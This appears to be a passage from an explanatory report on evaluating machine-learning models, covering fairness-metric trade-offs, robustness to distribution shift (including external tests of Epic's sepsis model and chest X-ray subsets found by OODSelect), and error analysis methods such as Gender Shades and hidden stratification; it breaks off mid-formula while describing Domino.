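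In this framework, a criterion takes some function of a person's features, averages it in each group and requires the averages to be equal. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the model flags and 0 for everyone else. If everybody in one group is 50 years old, and half of another group are 40 and half are 60, the groups meet a criterion that compares average age. They don't meet one that compares the share of people over 55, which is 0% in the first group and 50% in the second. Using both criteria reveals the difference between these groups, but other pairs of groups could meet both and still differ in some third way.

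The proof generalizes this by treating the difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures the vector along one direction, and the result is zero when the vector is perpendicular to that direction. Together, m criteria cover at most m dimensions. If all the results are zero and the groups still differ, the difference lies in the remaining dimensions, and a new criterion that measures along it will give a nonzero result. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

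How much this matters depends on how fairness is defined. The theorem defines it as the two groups' data having identical distributions, which is a very demanding standard. Under this definition, a difference in average height between men and women counts as remaining unfairness, even for a decision that does not involve height. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that the importance of a difference depends on the application, and their framework does not cover individual or causal fairness.

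The criterion that fails may also be unrelated to the model's decisions. For a yes/no flag and a yes/no outcome, the base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine all the proportions in the confusion matrix. If all three are equal across groups, so is every metric calculated from those proportions. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a finite list of criteria can certify data with finitely many possible values. A hospital that has carefully considered which errors matter can still check for them, but passing those checks doesn't show that the groups are alike in every respect.

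The theorem applies to real data. Matsui Smola and Smola took three datasets, including the COMPAS dataset, and matched the groups so that every feature had exactly the same average in each group. A statistical test still detected differences between the groups in all three datasets.

### How much inequality does a base-rate gap force?

Apart from the checklist result, these theorems are about exact equality, which few evaluators demand. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, and that the metrics then conflict much less. Whether that is right depends on how large a gap the base rates make unavoidable.

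Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate theorem, but it is too loose to settle the matter. If all three of their conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

At a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, so the theorem doesn't rule out the invented example, whose base rates differ by 0.30. At 1%, f is about 0.105, just small enough for the theorem to apply to Broward County, where the base rates differ by 0.12.

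Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact equation. For calibrated scores in groups A and B,

gap in base rates × shortfall in A = p_B × gap among the sick + (1 − p_B) × gap among the healthy

The gaps on the right are differences in average score between the groups, and p_B is the base rate in B. The shortfall, which measures how far A's scores are from perfect, is 1 minus the average score of A's sick people, plus the average score of its healthy people. In the example the shortfall is 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, so the left side is 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.192. The actual gaps are 0.14 among the sick and 0.20 among the healthy, and their weighted average is 0.192. No other calibrated score with the same shortfall in A could bring both gaps below 0.192.

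A calibrated score that contains no information gives everyone their group's base rate. Its shortfall is 1, and the whole base-rate gap reappears as a gap in average scores. A perfect score has a shortfall of 0. COMPAS is much closer to the uninformative score. If each defendant's score were the observed reoffending rate for their race and risk category, the shortfall among Black defendants would be 0.92, and about 11 points of the 12-point base-rate gap would reappear, well over a tolerance of 5 points. When base rates are only 4 points apart, however, the average gap required by the equation is at most 4 points, so the reply by Bell and colleagues works well for groups with similar base rates.

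For their own analysis, which concerns flags, they counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value, in whole percentages, that two groups could have at various base rates. When the three metrics had to be equal across the groups, there were 3,640 combinations, all at equal base rates. When each metric could differ by up to 10 points, there were 199,314. With a 5-point limit, many combinations remained for base rates less than 20 points apart, and there were more when the base rates were near 50%.

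A combination of rates that is arithmetically possible may still be out of reach for a real model. If COMPAS's rates for Black defendants stayed as they were, all three rates for white defendants could in principle come within about 6 points of them. That would require a gap of nearly 40 points between the true positive rate (78%) and the false positive rate (39%) among white defendants. At its usual threshold, COMPAS had a gap of 29 points. In the invented example, if group A's rates were fixed, group B's could not all come within even 10 points of them. The best true and false positive rates B could have within that tolerance, 90% and 10%, give a positive predictive value of 69%, which is 11 points below A's.

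Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks. For each task an optimisation program tried to select a given share of the people so that all three metrics were nearly equal across groups, without making the list less reliable. They fixed the share of errors on each list at 30%. Some of the results were:

| Task | Base rates | Shares of people for which a fair selection existed |
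|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, women and men | 44% and 49% | all |
| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban pupils | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Diabetes risk in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian German-language exam, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | none |
| Ukrainian-language exam, female and male pupils | 4% and 11% | none |

The last row shows that a gap of 6 points can be too much when the outcome is rare.

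A serious limitation of the experiment is that the program chose people using their true outcomes. The experiment shows that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find one from the features alone. The diabetes result is also less encouraging than it looks, because a list of 5% of the people, 70% of them correctly chosen, includes only about 6% of those at risk. The false negative rates are similar for women and men because the list misses nearly everyone at risk.

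A tolerance in percentage points is also lenient when errors are rare. False positive rates of 1% and 6% would pass a 5-point tolerance, even though one is six times the other. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) therefore measures unfairness by ratios instead.

### Can the origin of the data single out one metric?

The arithmetic behind the impossibility results does not depend on how the data arose. Chouldechova's identity holds for almost any confusion matrix, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that their theorem assumes no particular process behind the data. This limits another reply to impossibility results, which is that they often stem from hidden assumptions about that process. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite Liu and colleagues for this view.

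A causal account can predict which metric a well-made model will satisfy without adjustment. For example, a blood test may measure an effect of the disease. If the disease affects the blood in the same way in both groups, the same share of sick people in each will have a high result, and the raw result satisfies separation. Other models use causes of the disease, such as age and smoking. If these carry the same risk in both groups, an accurate risk score satisfies sufficiency, but the error rates may differ simply because one group is older or smokes more.

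Knowing which case applies helps an evaluator to interpret a gap. Unequal true positive rates at one cut-off of the blood test suggest that the test works less well in one group, whereas in the model built on causes they could be harmless in origin. But many medical records mix causes with symptoms, and the causal account has to come from outside the data. Nor does it settle who should bear the errors. A healthy person who has an unnecessary biopsy is no better off because the gap has an innocent explanation. (Why base rates and error rates differ between groups is the subject of a later section.)

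### Do some of the metrics measure the wrong thing?

If two metrics conflict, one of them may be a poor measure of fairness. Flores and colleagues argued this against ProPublica, saying that calibration was the right test of bias. The blood test in the previous section is the best support for their view, because its calibrated scores treated everyone with the same risk alike and still led to unequal true positive rates. Unequal error rates are therefore poor evidence that a model applies a harsher standard to one group.

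Differences in error rates can still be good evidence of harm. Chouldechova considers a simple hypothetical policy in which flagged defendants get longer sentences than others. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added a year, then at the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal this gap. If a flag led to drug treatment or other support, the same difference in false positive rates might count as an advantage.

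Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration by pointing out that if the same score means different risks in different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. A court that gave up calibration to equalise error rates could therefore encourage judges to take race into account.

Dai and Xiao draw the opposite conclusion from the conflict and would keep all the metrics. They argue that people disagree about what fairness requires, so dropping a metric removes somebody's view from the evaluation. This is a good reason to report several metrics side by side, but it is less help to a court that has to choose one threshold, since any choice will favour some metrics over others. Dai and Xiao leave the question of how large a violation of each metric is acceptable to further research. They also argue that training a model on conflicting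 metrics makes it more reliable on new data. But one of their main examples is a computer-vision model that learned to label the objects in a scene and estimate their distance, and those two tasks don't conflict in the way that equal error rates and calibration do.

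## Which metrics measure robustness to distribution shift?

The fairness metrics in the last two sections describe a model on one set of test data. A hospital or bank that adopts the model needs to know how well it will work on its own patients or borrowers, who can differ from the people in the original data in several ways:

- *Covariate shift*: the mix of features changes, but people with the same features have the same risk as before. For example, a hospital trains a model mainly on young adults and then uses it for patients of all ages.
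- *Label shift*: the base rate changes, but sick people still resemble the sick people in the original data, and healthy people the healthy ones. This can happen when a test moves from a specialist clinic to a general practice, where far fewer patients have the disease.
- *A changed relation between features and outcome* (also called concept shift): people with the same features now have a different risk. In a recession, borrowers with the same income and debts as before default more often.
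- *A changed mix of groups*: each group's data stay the same but the groups' shares change, as when the invented screening model moved to a district where 80% of patients belonged to group B.

Label shift can sharply lower a model's positive predictive value without changing the usual measures. Suppose a test flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, it flags 400 sick people and 100 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 80%. At a base rate of 5%, it flags 40 sick people and 190 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 17% and about five in six flags are wrong. The true and false positive rates, AUROC and accuracy are the same in both cases, so an external validation that reported only these figures would miss the drop.

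A hospital that knows its own base rate can correct for this. In the original data, half the people were sick, and the odds that a flagged person was sick were 4 to 1. Now 1 person in 20 is sick, so the odds that any given person is sick have fallen by a factor of 19. The odds for a flagged person fall by the same factor, to 4 to 19, which is a probability of 17%. The hospital can't correct for a changed relation this way, because the original data don't show the new relation.

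The same change can count as either kind of shift, depending on what the records contain. Suppose smoking is more common in a new district. This is covariate shift if the records include smoking status. If they don't, the relation between records and outcomes changes, because patients in the new district are at higher risk on average than patients with identical records in the training data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives unrecorded lifestyle factors as a reason to expect changed relations in medical data.

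### The metrics and their blind spots

| Metric | Definition | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| External performance | any ordinary metric, calculated on external data | labelled external data |
| Performance drop | original result minus external result | labelled data of both kinds |
| Worst-domain or worst-group accuracy | accuracy in whichever hospital, region or group has the lowest | enough labelled cases from each one |
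| Calibration error after the shift | difference between predicted risks and observed frequencies | scores and outcomes from external data |
| Effective robustness | external accuracy minus the accuracy that the original-data score predicts | results for many models on both kinds of data |
| Worst case within a set distance | lowest accuracy over all populations sufficiently similar to the original one | original data and a choice of distance |

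External performance is the most direct of these metrics, but each result applies to one place and period. The drop from performance on the original data can also mislead. A model that falls from 95% to 85% loses more than one that falls from 75% to 72%, but it is still the better model in the new place. The new cases may also be harder for any model. Liu and colleagues account for this with *relative regret*, which is the model's error on the new data divided by the lowest error achievable there, minus 1. If the model is wrong 30% of the time and the best local model is wrong 20% of the time, relative regret is 0.5. Calculating it requires training a good local model, and a hospital with enough data to do that may prefer to use the local model.

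Worst-domain accuracy is common in research on WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with real shifts. The datasets include tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, online comments about different demographic groups, and satellite images from later years. For the satellite images, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) scored each model by its accuracy in the worst region. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* offers 15 similar tasks for tabular data, including some from finance and health care. A worst-case score doesn't show how a model performs in the other domains, and chance tends to lower it. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of ten hospitals and the evaluator tested 100 patients in each, the lowest of the ten results would typically be about 74%. A later section covers training methods that aim directly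 at worst-group accuracy.

Calibration can suffer even when ranking does not, as the external test of ADNEX showed. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a test of two versions of a model on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. One version had an AUROC of 0.80, and the number of patients with sepsis was 1.4 times what it had predicted. The other ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.84, but the number with sepsis was 1.5 times its prediction. This ratio of observed to expected cases can miss errors, because overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others.

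Effective robustness is meant to distinguish models that handle a distribution shift well from models that are accurate in general. It is the difference between a model's accuracy on external data and the accuracy predicted by the trend across many models. Suppose models with 90% accuracy on the original data tend to have 75% on the external data. A model that scores 90% and 80% then has an effective robustness of 5 points. A model that scores 95% and 80%, where the trend predicts 82%, has an effective robustness of −2 points, although the two are equally accurate on the external data. Effective robustness is therefore a poor guide to which model to use, and it is meaningless without a stable trend.

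Evaluators need no external data to calculate a model's worst accuracy across all populations within a set distance of the original data. The invented screening model has an error rate of 15.5%. If no type of case can be more than twice as common as in the original data, the worst population has twice as many errors, and accuracy falls from 84.5% to 69%. If cases can be seven times as common, accuracy can fall to zero. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ODP-Bench* that training against such a worst case is too pessimistic. In this example, a real hospital is unlikely to receive only patients whom the model gets wrong. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it leaves out patients unlike any in the original data.

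### Splitting a drop into its causes

None of these figures explains why performance fell. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide a drop between changed inputs and a changed relation with the outcome. An invented model with one feature, age, shows how it works:

| | Share of original patients | Share of new patients | Error rate, original | Error rate, new |
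|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Older | 20% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

Overall error rises from 14% to 31%. The new patients are older, and the model also does worse at any given age. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues define a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to the kinds of people who are common in both datasets. If p is the share of some kind of person in the original data and q the share in the new data, the weight is proportional to

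p × q/(p + q)

Here that gives younger and older patients equal weight. The calculation then moves from the original data to the new data in three steps:

1. Change the age mix from the original to the shared one and keep the original error rates. Error rises from 14% to 20%, so 6 points are due to changed inputs.
2. Keep the shared age mix and switch to the new error rates. Error rises from 20% to 25%, so 5 points are due to a changed relation.
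3. Change the age mix from the shared to the new one. Error rises from 25% to 31%, so another 6 points are due to changed inputs.

Nobody can draw up such a table for dozens of features, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict whether a person comes from the original or the new data. They give the most weight to people whose origin the model can't predict. The method still requires labels from the new place, but only enough to test a model, usually far fewer than training one requires. The choice of shared distribution is partly arbitrary, but they tried alternatives and their conclusions changed little.

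They tested the method on shifts they had constructed, using US census data to predict who has a job. In one test, they trained a model on data from West Virginia without information on education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment, and a new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

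In another test, the training data contained nobody over 25. The method attributed the drop in accuracy to kinds of people who were rare or absent in training (step 3 above), and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were only under-represented, the first step accounted for more of the drop, and giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The split is useful mainly because collecting new data is much more expensive than reweighting existing data.

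Liu and colleagues applied the method to natural shifts in five datasets on US residents, taxi journeys and road accidents. In 169 cases, accuracy fell by more than 8 points when a model was used in a new place or period. A changed relation accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of these cases (their introduction gives 80%). For example, a model predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and 89% of the drop came from a changed relation. Adding one feature, how well a person speaks English, cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The datasets include no medical records or loans, and the count covers only large drops. Liu and colleagues expect changed relations to be rarer in image data, where people assign labels from the same image the model receives.

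An evaluator without access to a second site can still test the model on later data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) recounts the argument that all tabular data change over time, so test data should come from a later period than training data. This may still be too mild a test for a model that will be used in a new place. When Liu and colleagues predicted who has public health insurance, accuracy fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017 and by 16.5 points between Nebraska and Louisiana. A changed relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for only 13% of the first drop but 62% of the second.

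### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical-records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a proprietary sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a true positive rate of 33%. Calculated from the counts, the false positive rate was 17%, and about 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had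 failed to treat in time.

The fall in AUROC from about 0.8 to 0.63 reflects a stricter test as well as a change of patients, and the two figures alone can't show how much each contributed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The stricter test is the relevant one for a hospital, since an alert is of little use after treatment has started.

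According to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed even more of the sepsis cases, and changing the threshold does not change AUROC.

Michigan's result was fairly typical, but results varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so an average is a poor guide to how the model will perform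 at any particular hospital.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the true positive rate was 60%:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
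|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But performance still varies widely between sites, and their ranking depends on the metric. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC and the fewest false alarms among patients without sepsis, yet its alerts are less likely to be correct than Oregon's because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also don't transfer between sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

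These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs without that step. Wong and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version.

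### Does the original-data score predict the external one?

A buyer who can't test every model on local patients might choose the one with the best published score. Miller and colleagues found strong support for this approach in image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the original data against its accuracy on external data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.98 for satellite images from later years and above 0.99 for several standard collections of everyday photographs. Most models were less accurate on the external data, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

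The line appears when both axes use a *probit scale*, which stretches distances near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. More training data, longer training or different settings moved models along the line but not off it. Researchers calculate effective robustness from these trend lines.

The clearest exception was the WILDS dataset of breast cancer tissue slides. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

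Tabular data often break the pattern too. Liu and colleagues found an R² of 0.84 for an artificial shift from younger to older people, where the relation with the outcome stayed the same, but only 0.19 for a move from California to Puerto Rico and 0.04 for a road-accident model moved from California to Oregon. The score on the original data was therefore least useful where the relation had changed, and such changes were also the usual cause of large drops.

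### Subsets on which better models do worse

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. In the COVID-19 example, the shortcuts were traces of how and where staff took the chest images. Researchers have often taken accuracy on the line as a sign that shortcuts are rare, since relying on a shortcut should raise accuracy on the original data and lower it on external data.

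*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that average accuracy can hide these failures. Suppose a strong and a weak model are tested on 100 external images. On 60 of them, the strong model is right 50% of the time and the weak one 55%. On the other 40, the strong model is right 95% of the time and the weak one 60%. Overall, the strong model classifies 68 images correctly and the weak one 57, even though the strong model is less accurate on the larger group.

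Their method, OODSelect, searches for such subsets as follows:

1. Train many models on the same original data, with different designs, settings and starting points. The number ranged from 710 to 4,200 per dataset.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out original data, and record which external images it classifies correctly.
3. Fix a subset size, and look for the subset of that size for which original accuracy and subset accuracy have the lowest possible correlation across models.

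There are far too many subsets to try them all. The program instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation + λ × (target size − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to its intended size, and λ sets how strictly. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose the best version of it, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. This split guards against a subset that merely fits the quirks of particular models.

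Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image shows anything abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all the images in the fifth collection, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total), it was about −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on the new images. An appendix gives −0.46 for the same subset size, with a standard error of 0.14. The correlation was −0.83 at 50,000 images and had vanished by 60,000, so the reversal holds for well over half of the images, but the exact limit is uncertain.

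The size of such subsets varied greatly. In the tissue slides, they covered about a quarter of the images from one new hospital and 40% of those from another. In PACS, a collection of sketches and photographs, they covered only 6%.

### Is a subset found by search evidence of shortcuts?

A search through 71,433 images for a negative correlation might find one by construction. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that large subsets of this kind don't exist in every dataset, and that the reversal also appears in models that played no part in the search. They also tested several other explanations:

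| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any smaller subset would do | 55,000 random X-rays | correlation of 0.84 |
| The images are simply hard | the 55,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong | correlation of 0.84 |
| A few extreme models create the pattern | correlation of ranks on the selected 55,000 | −0.32 |
| Similar models make similar mistakes | different families of model for search and test | weaker reversal, same conclusion |
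| The images are unusual | images least like the original data | correlation often positive |

Difficulty may explain part of the pattern in smaller subsets. The correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays, but OODSelect found a subset of the same size with a correlation of −0.98. Normal X-rays made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full external set, so a change in base rate does not explain the pattern. The selected subset had a larger share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs (68% against 61%), and models that improved overall did worse on patients with these conditions. Subsets of different sizes, each found by a separate search, also overlapped more than expected by chance.

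These checks are convincing evidence that the reversal is real for these images, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause it. The five X-ray collections followed different labelling guidelines. A model that learned the conventions of the first four very well would be marked wrong wherever the fifth follows a different one, and the correlation would turn negative without any shortcut. The check on hard images accounts for random labelling errors but not for systematic differences like these. The test also used new models but not new images, so it doesn't provide a rule for recognising the affected patients. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate descriptions of the subsets automatically, but found the results inconsistent. In the published abstract, they claim only that the overall correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, whereas they wrote "is often" in an earlier version.

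Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations show a tendency across many models but don't prove that the top model performs worst. Still, a hospital that chose an X-ray model by average score alone could well have picked one that performs worse than an alternative for most of its patients.

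### Predicting external performance without labels

Labelling data from a new hospital takes time and money, so researchers have tried to predict a model's performance there from unlabelled data. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of original cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The predicted accuracy at the new hospital is the share of its cases above the same threshold. Another method uses how often different models agree with one another.

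Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 models. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and true accuracies, where 1 means the predictions ranked the models perfectly. The average over the ten methods was 0.75 for photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar defects, 0.19 for the breast cancer slides, and −0.25 for a subgroup of ill women in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

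Two other datasets with deliberately strong shortcuts gave average correlations close to zero. In one, a dataset of celebrity faces, most blond people in the training data are women. Models learn to use sex as a shortcut for hair colour, so they classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will predict that such a model performs well. When Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on subgroups without strong shortcuts, the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. Those subgroups came from a different dataset, so the comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

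The averages somewhat understate how well the better methods did, because one of the ten methods gave negative correlations on most datasets. But no method was reliable on every dataset. The method that did best on CheXpert, with a correlation of 0.78, had a correlation of −0.85 on a dataset of online comments, and a hospital without labels could not have known which result to expect.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) cites proofs that a loss of performance can't in general be predicted without labels. If patients at a new hospital have the same features as before but a different risk, their unlabelled records look just like the old ones. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the new setting helps considerably, but when the outcome is rare, finding enough cases means checking many records. To measure a true positive rate of about 60% to within 7 points, a hospital needs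 roughly 200 patients with the disease. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, that means checking the outcomes of almost 5,000 visits.

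## How does error analysis find the cases on which a model fails?

The OODSelect search picked out thousands of X-rays on which better models did worse, but nobody could reliably describe what those X-rays had in common. Error analysis aims for such a description. It turns a pile of individual mistakes into a statement that somebody can check and act on, such as "the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain". The full procedure has six steps:

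1. Collect the model's errors on data kept out of training.
2. Form a hypothesis about what some of the errors have in common.
3. Define the slice clearly enough to decide whether any case belongs to it, including cases the model got right.
4. Measure performance on the slice in fresh data, since the data that suggested a hypothesis will tend to confirm it.
5. Find the cause.
6. Repair the model or restrict its use, then measure the slice again.

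The third step matters because errors alone don't show how they differ from the cases the model got right. Suppose the hospital reviews the 80 sick people whom the invented screening model missed in group B and finds that half had scans from an old scanner. To tell whether the scanner matters, the hospital also needs to check the 120 sick people the model caught. If 60 of them had scans from the old scanner, the model misses 40 out of 100 sick people with either scanner, so the scanner makes no difference. If only 10 did, the model misses 40 out of 50 on the old scanner (80%) and 40 out of 150 on the newer ones (27%).

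### Slices named in advance

The easiest hypotheses to test concern groups that already have names, such as age groups, hospitals or types of scanner. A well-known early example is a test of three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The programs' error rates were:

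| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals add up only if it is the share of each group that the program got wrong.)

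Separate comparisons by sex and by skin type would have understated the problem. Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men and fairly well on lighter-skinned women, so an evaluator would not have expected a 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women from either result.

Poor photographs might have caused the errors, because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members alone, whose portraits were similar in resolution to the European ones and whose skin types varied most. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. Image quality can't fully explain that, although only about 27 of the 437 were lighter-skinned women. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shapes or styles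 of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data could be responsible.

All three companies released new versions within about seven months. On the same portraits in August 2018, the new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower, though IBM's program still had a gap of almost 17 points between its best-served and worst-served groups. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reported gaps between men and women of nearly 3% for Microsoft and nearly 10% for Face++ on photographs of cricketers from richer countries. Because the photographs differ, these figures don't show how much either program has changed since 2018.

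### Slices nobody had recorded

An evaluator can compare only the groups that appear in the records. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied what happens when a label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case that the records don't distinguish. They call this *hidden stratification*.

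The paper's main example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each image of a collapsed lung in the test set showed a drain. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors were already treating. The model did worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

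Another model detected 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of an uncommon type. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure reflects about four misses. A separate model, which detects abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60% of the X-rays with that disease as abnormal, so some of the model's apparent errors on these X-rays may have been errors in the labels.

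Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden slices. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance, but they may leave some out. They can also look through the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they can easily miss a rare pattern. Alternatively, an algorithm can group similar images, and people can then examine the groups with the most errors. When the researchers tried a simple grouping method on the collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method failed to separate the known subtypes on the arm and hand X-rays.

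### Searching tables and clustering images

Automated *slice discovery* is easiest when the data are already in a table. According to *VISLIX* (2025), tools such as DivExplorer and SliceLine look for combinations of values that often occur together. A slice might be "over 75, admitted at night, North clinic". With 20 yes/no columns, there are 760 slices defined by two conditions and 9,120 defined by three, so the algorithms save time by ignoring combinations with too few cases. Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so the algorithms can also skip any longer combination that contains one they have ignored. The resulting slices need no interpretation, because their conditions define them. But the search can't find a slice that depends on something not recorded in any column, such as whether a patient has a chest drain.

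For images, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method with three steps.

A separate model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar images have similar numbers. Domino uses a model trained on images paired with text, so a picture of a snowy road and the words "snowy road" get similar embeddings.

**Cluster.** The algorithm groups the cases by content, true label and prediction together. It looks for the clusters that maximise

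sum over cases of log [sum over clusters of P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × (P(label | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster))^γ]

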